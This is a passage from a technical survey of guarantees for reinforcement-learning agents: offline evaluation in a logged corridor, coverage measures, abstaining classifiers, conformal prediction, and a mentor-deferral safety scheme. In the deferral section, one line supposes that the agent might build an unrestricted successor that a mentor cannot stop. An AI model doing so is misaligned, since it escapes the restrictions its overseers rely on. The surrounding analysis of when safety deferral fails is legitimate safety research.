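The usual coverage ratio shows the same gap between states and histories. For the target policy, the ratio is at most 12 over lane-action pairs but at least 22,445 over histories with a horizon of 24.

### How many episodes the corridor takes

Jajoo proves that estimating the target's value to within 1/8, with a failure probability of at most δ, takes a number of episodes proportional to (3/2)^H × log(1/δ). This holds for every method, even one with unlimited computing power and complete descriptions of both environments and the target policy. The best method discards every episode with a gate, checks whether the rest earned a coin more often than not, and chooses the environment that fits. If the counts are equal, it picks one of the two at random.

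The next table gives the exact number of episodes at which this method is right 90% of the time.

| Horizon | Episodes without a gate | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 7 | 43 |
| 8 | 1 in 34 | 219 |
| 12 | 1 in 173 | 1,110 |
| 16 | 1 in 876 | 5,618 |
| 20 | 1 in 4,434 | 28,441 |
| 24 | 1 in 22,445 | 143,982 |

In every row, the log contains an average of about 6.4 informative episodes. Jajoo also simulated the corridor action by action, with 512 datasets at each of these sizes, and the method failed in 8.6% to 10.2% of them.

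Two controls confirm the source of the difficulty. When the target policy collects the data, every episode is informative and seven are enough at any horizon. Four episodes are enough when the original logger collects the data but the log shows the lane after the first move, because a third of all episodes begin with "continue" and any one of these is enough to answer the question.

The proof checker Lean has verified the proofs of the main theorem, the best method's exact error, and the matching bounds on the number of episodes.

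*Revealing After Overwriting* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) independently settled the same case. Its logger preserves the deciding fact with probability 1/4 at each step, so the number of episodes needed grows as 4^(H−1). Later observations reveal the hidden state even if one ignores the logger's actions. A variant is just as hard for an engineer who knows exactly how these observations depend on the state, averaged over the logger's histories.

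This averaging is the weak point of the outcome condition. In environment A of the corridor, a first "continue" and a first upper gate both lead to the upper lane. The logger then continues with probability 2/3 in one case and 1/6 in the other, so the lane alone doesn't determine what the record will contain. Counting the logger's memory as part of the hidden state would fix this, but "no gate so far" would then become a separate state, so rare that the belief coverage constant grows as (3/2)^H.

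Luo and colleagues also give a sufficient condition. For each candidate model, some function of the observable record must equal the target's future value on average after every history, not just on average over histories. The same function must work in all candidate environments, and its mean square must stay bounded. With action and belief coverage as well, a polynomial number of episodes is enough. In their hard variant, a function that is correct only on average over histories has a mean square below 2,660 at any horizon, but for one that is correct after every history, the mean square is of order 4^(H−2).

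### Environments and policies that forget

The corridor is a worst case, and Jajoo doesn't present it as typical of navigation tasks. The lower bound applies to a fixed log, so it doesn't limit an engineer who can collect new data, as the seven-episode control shows. The bound also depends on an environment where the effect of the first move lasts until the end unless a gate erases it.

Suppose instead that at every step after the first, a gust of wind has a 10% chance of putting the agent in a random lane. With a horizon of 24, the first move then determines the final lane in only about 10% of the target's episodes. The logs are no more informative than before, but the target's value is now 0.475 in environment A and 0.525 in B, so an engineer who answers 0.5 without looking at any data is off by only 0.025.

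Zhu and Lu (2026), in *A Covering Framework for Offline POMDPs Learning using Belief Space Metric*, prove positive results for problems with this kind of stability. They treat histories that lead to similar beliefs as one, which is reasonable if the target policy acts similarly on similar beliefs and its value also changes gradually with the belief. The data then have to cover groups of beliefs instead of individual histories. In favourable cases, the number of groups stays manageable even when the horizon is unlimited, but halving the guaranteed error takes about 256 times as much data.

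Their other approach uses a window of the last T steps. If those steps nearly determine how a policy acts, the logged data has to cover only the hidden state and those steps. With three actions and one possible observation per step, there are 243 different records of five steps and about 280 billion of 24 steps. When the required window grows only with the logarithm of the desired precision, halving the guaranteed error takes about 16 times as much data. For one family of methods, which estimate value from later observations, the logging and target policies must stop depending on the distant past, but the environment can depend on it indefinitely.

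These results don't conflict with the lower bound, because the effect of early steps on the corridor's logger doesn't fade. After an upper gate and 20 continues, the logger continues with probability 1/6. After 21 continues and no gate, the probability is 2/3, although the last 20 steps are the same. So a logger with only three memory states can still require a window as long as the episode. Zhu and Lu's guarantees also assume that the value functions available to the method include the right ones. Their paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show how often real problems meet its conditions.

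### Designing the log

An engineer who can choose the logging policy should have it follow the target policy from start to finish in some episodes. In the 24-step corridor, running the target policy in 10% of episodes makes at least a tenth of the log informative, so about 65 episodes are enough instead of 143,982.

As in the ten-digit lock, the logger has to choose the policy once per episode. If it instead switched to the target policy with probability 10% at each step, an episode without gates would have probability 0.4 × 0.7²², or about one in 6,400, and the engineer would need roughly 41,000 episodes.

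Before collecting anything, the engineer can check the action-probability ratios along the candidate's episodes in a rough simulator. This check is needed even with good state coverage when the states are hidden and the logger has a memory. If the corridor's logger were memoryless and picked every action uniformly, an early lane would almost never affect the final reward, and C_F itself would grow exponentially. The data would be no better, but the constants would no longer make the data look good.

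When running full episodes of the candidate policy is too dangerous or expensive, recording more information can help. Luo and colleagues analyse a sensor that reads the hidden fact before the logger can erase it. If the engineer knows the sensor's accuracy and takes a fixed average number of readings per episode, the required number of episodes does not depend on the horizon.

A sensor with an unknown bias is less useful by itself, because the engineer can't tell whether a high average reading comes from the bias or from the fact of interest. The exponential cost then remains, even with an early reading in every eligible episode. Readings taken just after a reset solve this. They contain nothing about the erased fact, but the engineer knows how often a reset produces each value, so they reveal the bias. With an average of u early readings and v calibration readings per episode, an accuracy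 of ε takes at most on the order of

(u + v) / (u v ε²)

episodes at any horizon. The formula becomes infinite if either kind of reading is missing.

A more general approach is to search for the logging policy that makes the estimate most accurate. *Evaluation-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes work from 2017 that does this for importance-sampling estimates by minimising their mean squared error. The paper itself addresses the reverse problem of choosing a candidate policy when the data already exist. Its method searches for a policy that performs well and whose value can be estimated accurately from those data.

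## Guarantees for histories absent from training

In the two-lane corridor, the logger occasionally produces an informative episode, so collecting more episodes eventually yields enough of them. Collecting more does not help with a history that the simulation policy never produces. Any guarantee about such a history requires either an assumption that links it to the training data or a system that is allowed to withhold a definite answer.

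### Two worlds with the same training data

Suppose every training episode on a casino machine consists of left pulls. The right lever pays 10% of the time in one possible world and 90% of the time in another, and the worlds are otherwise identical. Every training record then has the same probability in both worlds, so a training procedure produces the same network in both, or the same distribution of networks if it uses random numbers. If a network forecasts that a right pull pays with probability p, its errors in the two worlds are |p − 0.1| and |p − 0.9|. These add up to at least 0.8, so the forecast is off by 0.4 or more in at least one of the worlds.

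This holds for any architecture, optimiser and amount of data. The earlier bound for poorly covered branches is consistent with it, because that bound stays small only when the deployed policy rarely enters such branches. A prior over the two worlds does give a definite forecast, such as 18% if the first world is nine times as likely as the second, but the training data provide no test of that ratio. Suwandi draws the same conclusion from the one-step example with the untried action, namely that a general guarantee for control needs either some information about actions missing from the data or a restriction on what effects those actions can have.

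### Coverage of features

A hospital has records of 500 patients who took drug A and 500 who took drug B, and wants to know what happens when a patient takes both. No patient has taken both, so the coverage ratio is infinite. But if the drugs' effects are additive, and drug A lowers blood pressure by 8 points on average and drug B by 6, then taking both lowers it by 14 on average.

Jiang and Xie describe a measure of coverage for such linear models. Write each treatment as a list of features: (1, 0) for drug A, (0, 1) for drug B and (1, 1) for both. Let x̄ be the average list under the target policy, and let Σ be the average of xxᵀ over the data. The measure is

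C = x̄ᵀ Σ⁻¹ x̄.

For the hospital, Σ has ½ in each diagonal entry and zeros elsewhere, so C = 1/½ + 1/½ = 4. The standard error of the estimate is the standard deviation of individual outcomes times √(C/n). If that standard deviation is 10 points, 1,000 records give a standard error of 0.63 points, twice what 1,000 records of patients on both drugs would give.

The data only have to cover the target policy's average feature list. Suppose all 1,000 patients had taken both drugs, and the hospital wanted the average effect of giving each patient one drug at random. That average is half the combined effect, so the data determine it (C = ¼) even though they don't determine either drug's effect alone. Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation*, point out that the error bound for a single target policy doesn't grow with the number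 of features, because the estimate has to be accurate in only one direction.

The 14-point estimate depends entirely on the assumption of linearity. If the drugs interact, the combined effect might be 2 points, and the hospital's original records would look the same.

When decisions extend over many steps, a correct linear model may not be enough. A common method, fitted Q-evaluation, starts with a guess at the value function and repeatedly fits a new estimate to the reward plus the discounted value of the next state under the previous estimate. Jiang and Xie cite a 1996 result that this can diverge even with unlimited data and a linear model that contains the exact answer. For example, two states might have a single feature, equal to 1 in the first state and 2 in the second. Both states lead to the second, and every reward is zero, so the correct weight on the feature is zero. If the data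 contain both states equally often and the discount factor is 0.99, each round of fitting multiplies the weight by 1.188, so a starting weight of 1 grows to about 5,500 after 50 rounds.

Most guarantees of this kind therefore assume *Bellman completeness*, which means that for any function in the model class, the reward plus the function's discounted value at the next step is also a function in the class. The example violates this condition because this calculation gives both states the same value, while every function in the class gives the second state twice the value of the first. Enlarging the class doesn't necessarily help, since each added function has to meet the condition too.

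Amortila and colleagues analyse a method that solves for the weight directly. In the example, its equation is 2.5w = 2.97w, which correctly gives w = 0. Apart from technical conditions, their guarantee requires only that the true value function be linear in the features. They measure coverage by how the features evolve from step to step, and this measure can be infinite even when the data contain every state. For instance, if the discount factor is 5/6, the equation becomes 2.5w = 2.5w, which any weight satisfies.

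### Grouping histories

In the children's game of hot and cold, a player who learned to find nearby objects can also find distant ones. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Mustakim and Lehnert, 2026) studies a version of this game on an infinite grid. After each move, the agent observes only whether it got closer to the goal ("warm") or farther away ("cold"). It starts within three steps of the goal in training and more than three steps away in testing.

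The agent can still succeed if it treats many histories as equivalent. For near-optimal play, it only needs to sort its histories into eight groups, one for each direction of movement, and these groups mean the same thing at any distance. Mustakim and Lehnert bound the return that an agent loses in testing when it learns the best policy for the grouped training task:

lost return ≤ 1/(1 − γ) × Σ (grouping error + difference between the grouped tasks).

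Here γ is the discount factor. The grouping error measures how much the rewards and transitions of individual histories differ from those of their group. The other term measures how much the groups' rewards and transitions differ between training and testing. The sum runs over two policies, the best one for the test and the agent's own, and weights each error by how often the policy encounters it in the test.

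Because of these weights, training data alone can't show that the bound is small. Suppose "warm" and "cold" swapped meanings more than ten steps from the goal. Training would look the same, but in testing the agent would walk away from the goal. The theorem replaces an assumption about every unseen history with one about a small number of groups, and an engineer may be able to justify that assumption from knowledge of the task.

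Using fewer groups also helps because training is more likely to visit every group. If the groups' visit frequencies are drawn uniformly at random, part of the bound grows with (m − 1)/(T + m − 1), where m is the number of groups and T is the number of training steps. With 1,000 training steps, this fraction is 0.7% for 8 groups and 80% for 4,096. But too few groups also cause errors. When Mustakim and Lehnert grouped histories by their most recent steps, an agent that used only one or two steps did significantly worse than one that used four.

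### A bound for any sequence of inputs

Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, derives a bound for neural networks that makes no assumption about where the inputs come from. A learner receives an input, forecasts a yes-or-no label, sees the label and updates by Bayes' rule. Its hypotheses are all the settings of a network's weights within a large box, with a uniform prior. For any weight setting w*, any tolerance ε and any sequence of N inputs,

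learner's total log loss ≤ total log loss of w* + C + Nε.

C is the number of bits needed to pick out w* from the box. It equals minus the base-2 logarithm of the share of the box whose networks match the log-probabilities of w* to within ε bits on every possible input.

The proof starts from the learner's total loss, which is minus the logarithm of the average probability that networks in the box assign to the whole sequence of labels. Dropping the contributions of all networks except those close to w* can only lower this average. The remaining networks make up a fraction 2⁻ᶜ of the box, and each assigns the labels at least 2^(−Nε) times the probability that w* assigns them. Taking logarithms gives the bound.

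If one network in 1,024 matches w* exactly, the learner loses at most ten bits more than w* over the whole sequence, even if the inputs change completely halfway through. This is consistent with the two-worlds argument, because the learner may lose all ten bits after the change. Suppose the networks agree on the old inputs, but half of them answer yes on the new ones and half answer no. However long the learner trains on old inputs, it gives yes a 50% probability on the first new input and loses one bit. The label then shows which half is right. A learner that stopped receiving labels after training would lose one bit on every new input.

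When a system predicts observations, the next observation supplies the label. The bound then resembles the one for the exact Bayesian mixture, whose error in an environment of weight w is of order log₂(1/w). Both guarantees depend on how good the prior is. Bushnaq leaves open how to estimate C for real networks, and which architectures have a prior that favours simple programs. An architecture that can run programs may not have such a prior. If a good predictor occupies a tiny part of the box, C can be too large for the bound to be useful. Excluding inputs that will never occur, such as images above a certain brightness, can reduce C.

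The bound also covers exact Bayesian learning, which averages over all weight settings. Ordinary training finds a single setting, and the proof does not cover how that setting behaves on new inputs.

### Declining to answer

A system that may refuse to answer doesn't need some of these assumptions. Suppose the safe doses of a drug form an unknown interval, and tests have shown that 3, 4 and 5 milligrams are safe and that 1 and 8 are not. A classifier can answer "safe" from 3 to 5 milligrams, answer "unsafe" at 1 or below and at 8 or above, and refuse to answer for all other doses. This classifier can't make a mistake, whatever doses it has to classify.

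*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) extends this idea to any class of yes-or-no rules with limited complexity. Its algorithm trains a classifier on labelled examples, then searches for another rule in the class that agrees with the classifier on the training inputs but often disagrees with it on the unlabelled test inputs. The algorithm abstains wherever the two differ and repeats the search.

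"Beyond Perturbations: Learning Guarantees with Arbitrary Adversarial Test Examples" proves that the rate of wrong answers on test inputs plus the rate of refusals on training inputs is at most of order √(d/n), up to logarithmic factors. Here d measures the complexity of the class of rules being learned, and n is the number of training inputs and also the number of test inputs. The result makes no assumption about the test distribution, but the correct rule must belong to the class and be the same in training and testing. The refusal rate on test inputs is bounded only by the refusal rate on training inputs plus the total variation distance between the two distributions. This distance is 1 if the distributions don't overlap, so a system that meets only new inputs may refuse to answer all of them.

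The unlabelled test inputs are essential because, without them, an adversary who finds a single mistake can fill the test set with it. Goldwasser and colleagues trained the simplest version of a related algorithm on handwritten lower-case letters and tested it on a mixture of lower and upper case. It was highly accurate on the letters it accepted, and most of those it rejected were capitals.

In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) let the learner accept or reject the test distribution as a whole. If it accepts, its classifier must have a low error rate on the test inputs, whatever their distribution. It must accept if the test inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs. Both conditions hold with high probability.

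One of their algorithms compares the averages of products of up to k input variables in the two datasets, and rejects if any differ noticeably. Otherwise it fits a polynomial of degree k to the training labels. This works because the squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so if the averages match, two polynomials that nearly agree on the training inputs also nearly agree on the test inputs. The method covers several standard classes, including decision trees, when the training inputs have a suitable distribution. For some other classes, any such test takes time exponential in the number of input variables, although ordinary learning is much faster.

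Random presses of the ten-digit lock follow one of the suitable distributions, since each string of digits is equally likely. But a deployment policy that always presses 0 fails the simplest comparison, because its share of 1s is zero instead of one half. The test would correctly reject the model, but the engineer still wouldn't know what pressing ten zeros does. The test may also reject harmless changes, since it is only required to accept when the distributions are identical.

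Both results concern a batch of test inputs, whereas an agent's answers change its later inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues allow an adversary to choose the batch after seeing the trained classifier, which is at least as bad as anything a planner would do. But the learner has to see the entire batch before deciding what to reject. They note that when arbitrary inputs come one at a time, with immediate feedback, even intervals are impossible to learn. Research on the online problem continues, for example in Montasser's *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (2026).

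An engineer can still apply the batch result to a frozen policy by running it in a simulator, collecting one unlabelled history from a random step of each episode, and working out which histories to reject. In deployment, the system behaves exactly as it did in the simulator until the first rejected history, when it stops or hands over control. If the rate of accepted mistakes per step is at most ε, an episode of H steps therefore contains at most εH of them on average. This is useful when histories are easy to generate but expert labels are expensive.

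### Prediction sets

*Conformal prediction* gives a set of possible outcomes that contains the true outcome with a chosen probability. Suppose a model predicts travel times, and an engineer has 99 recorded trips that were not used to train it. If the next trip comes from the same source, the model's error on it is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors. The set of travel times that would keep this error out of the ten largest therefore contains the true time with probability 90%. This holds however bad the model is, although a bad model produces wide sets.

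Under covariate shift, the ranks are no longer equally likely. The engineer can correct for this by weighting each recorded case, and the new one, by the ratio of its probability in deployment to its probability in the recorded data. If only the policy changes, a history's weight is the product of its action-probability ratios.

The weights also show when there is too little relevant data. Suppose the ten-digit lock pays a variable number of coins and the recorded episodes come from random presses. For a deployment policy that always presses 0, only recorded episodes with ten zeros have positive weight, and each has the same weight as the new episode. To exclude any payout from a 90% set, the new episode must have at most 10% of the total weight. This requires at least nine recorded episodes with ten zeros, which takes about 9,200 random episodes. If the simulation policy never produces ten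 zeros, the new episode has all the weight, and the set is still valid but useless because it always includes every possible payout.

This method requires that the recorded cases had no influence on the deployment policy. If they did, the shift is a feedback shift, and the method of Fannjiang and colleagues requires the ratio for hypothetical datasets as well as the real one. An engineer can avoid this by freezing the policy and then constructing the prediction sets from recorded episodes that were not used to choose it. If the policy later learns from those episodes, the shift becomes a feedback shift.

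The guarantee also holds only on average over deployment, so a 90% set can be wrong every time on a type of history that makes up 5% of cases. If a system makes a new 90% set at every step, the chance that at least one is wrong can be far more than 10%.

*COINS* (Li, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) controls this last risk when information about a single case comes in stages. In its medical example, a system first sees a patient's clinical features and may then order a biopsy. With 99 recorded patients and a limit of 10%, the method can make ten exclusions in total across the stages. For each candidate diagnosis, it adds the new patient to the 99, labelled with that diagnosis, and excludes the patients whose diagnoses fit the model worst. If the new patient is excluded, that diagnosis is permanently ruled out. The chance that the true diagnosis is ever ruled out is then at most 10%. The paper also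 describes a weighted version for covariate shift. However, the stages only reveal more about a disease the patient already has, while an agent's actions can change the outcome it is trying to predict.

### The error budget at one history

A system can also request help when it reaches an unusual situation. To decide when to do so, it has to predict how well it will perform, given the history it has just observed. The training error budget is an average over whole episodes, but an engineer needs to know how large the error can be after that particular history.

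Let p(h) be the probability that a training episode passes through history h, and let η(h) be the excess log loss from that point on, averaged over the simulation policy's possible continuations. The episode budget η is a sum of local errors, each weighted by its occupancy. The terms for h and everything after it add up to p(h) × η(h). All the other terms are zero or positive, so p(h) × η(h) ≤ η, and

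η(h) ≤ η / p(h).

Suwandi uses a two-step example to show that the division by p(h) is unavoidable. In one version, a warning light comes on in one episode in 1,000, and the machine then never pays. The learned model is exact except that it assigns a 50% chance to a payout after the light. This error adds one bit of loss in the episodes where the light comes on, so the episode budget is 0.001 bits. Once the light is on, the budget is 0.001/0.001 = 1 bit, and the model's estimate of the expected payout is off by 0.5.

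Any one long history is usually so rare that the formula gives no useful bound for it. The formula is more useful for an alarm that many histories can trigger. Each episode has at most one first alarm, so the histories at which the alarm first sounds share a single episode budget. If the alarm sounds in 1% of training episodes and the episode budget is 0.001 bits, the budget at the first alarm is at most 0.1 bits on average. For returns between 0 and 1, the average value error there is then at most 0.19 if the system continues with the simulation policy. If it continues with another policy, the budget is multiplied by the coverage ratio from the alarm onwards. Later alarms in the same episode don't each get a separate budget, and a history with zero training probability has no guarantee.

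### Deferring to a mentor

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an idealised agent that hands control to a trusted mentor, either a human operator or a program, in unfamiliar situations. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior includes environments where the reward can fall to −L, a large negative number. After a long run of good rewards, the agent therefore expects that trying anything new would gain it little and could lose it a lot.

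At every step, the agent calculates the highest expected value that any policy could achieve, on a scale from −L to 1. If this value is −1 or less, a mentor chooses the action. Otherwise the agent usually acts on its own. If it gives a probability q to receiving −L from now on, the value is at most

(1 − q) × 1 − q × L = 1 − (L + 1)q.

With L = 999, the agent therefore defers whenever q is at least 0.2%.

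The two-worlds argument can give an agent a reason for caution. For every event that a program can recognise, the prior includes environments that match all experience so far but give a reward of −L forever once the event has happened. Histories without the event can't rule these environments out, so they keep a probability of at least order 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is at least a constant times 2ᴷ, the agent never causes the event on its own before a mentor has caused it. The guarantee therefore covers even catastrophes that the mentors can't recognise, as long as they avoid causing them.

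The agent also lets a mentor act at random times, with decreasing frequency, to learn from the mentor's actions. As a result, it eventually performs at least about as well as its best mentor at almost every step. The expected number of steps with a value of −1 or less is at most L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w), where w is the prior weight of the true environment. For L = 999, γ = 0.99 and w = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, this is about 7 million steps over an unlimited lifetime.

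Ebtekar and Cohen discuss several limitations of the design. No program can compute the agent's exact behaviour. The agent avoids harmless novelties along with harmful ones, so it may never achieve results that its mentors could not. The mentors have to be safe even in situations the agent got them into. The agent might also create a successor without the same restrictions, which a mentor may be unable to stop.

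### A safety margin for a learned model

A real agent would have to estimate the value with a learned approximation, which can be wrong about when to defer. Suwandi calculates how far the estimate can be trusted in a version with a fixed horizon. Let b be an upper bound on the total variation distance between the ideal and the learned predictions, valid for every policy the agent considers. Returns range from −L to 1, so the estimated value can be off by up to (L + 1)b. If the planner's search also falls short by up to ζ, the ideal and learned agents make the same decision whenever the ideal value is more than

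(L + 1)b + ζ

away from the threshold. To be safe, the learned agent can raise its threshold by (L + 1)b. It then defers every time the ideal agent would, and sometimes when the ideal agent wouldn't.

The agent always defers if this margin is 2 or more, because the value can't exceed 1 and the threshold is −1. With L = 999, b must be below 0.002 to avoid this. Even with a coverage ratio of 1, the bound from Pinsker's inequality requires a budget below 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ bits at the current history. If training produced that history once in 1,000 episodes, the episode budget must be below 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ bits. If the agent considers even one policy that goes straight into a branch missing from training, the only value of b that holds in general is 1, so the agent always defers.

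The two requirements on L conflict. Guarding against an event whose description is one bit longer requires doubling L, which cuts the permissible budget to about a quarter. Suwandi cautions that a larger L doesn't necessarily make a real agent less safe, because it also changes the values and the agent's choices.

### Unsafe actions between deferrals

Even a learned agent that defers at exactly the right moments can act dangerously the rest of the time. Suwandi shows this with the earlier example of a slot machine that can be one of two kinds, where a model error, however small, makes the learned agent pull the right lever when the ideal agent pulls the left. Suppose each agent defers if its best expected payout is zero or less. That payout is 0.5 for the ideal agent and 0.51 for the learned agent, so neither defers. If getting no payout counts as a disaster, then on the kind of machine where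 only the left lever pays, the learned agent always causes a disaster and the ideal agent never does.

The deferral rule can't detect the difference because it checks only the best value averaged over environments. That average doesn't show which action the agent takes or what the action does in a particular environment. A bound on the model's error isn't enough either, because it only limits the error in the model's estimate of the probability of a disaster under a given policy. It doesn't make that probability zero or compare the learned agent's policy with the ideal one.

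The guarantee for Golden Handcuffs concerns an agent with exact predictions, so the example doesn't refute it. But the example shows that the guarantee doesn't automatically carry over to an approximation. Suwandi lists the conditions that would preserve it as an open problem. Until someone finds them, an engineer has to test what the agent does when it decides not to ask for help, separately in each kind of environment.
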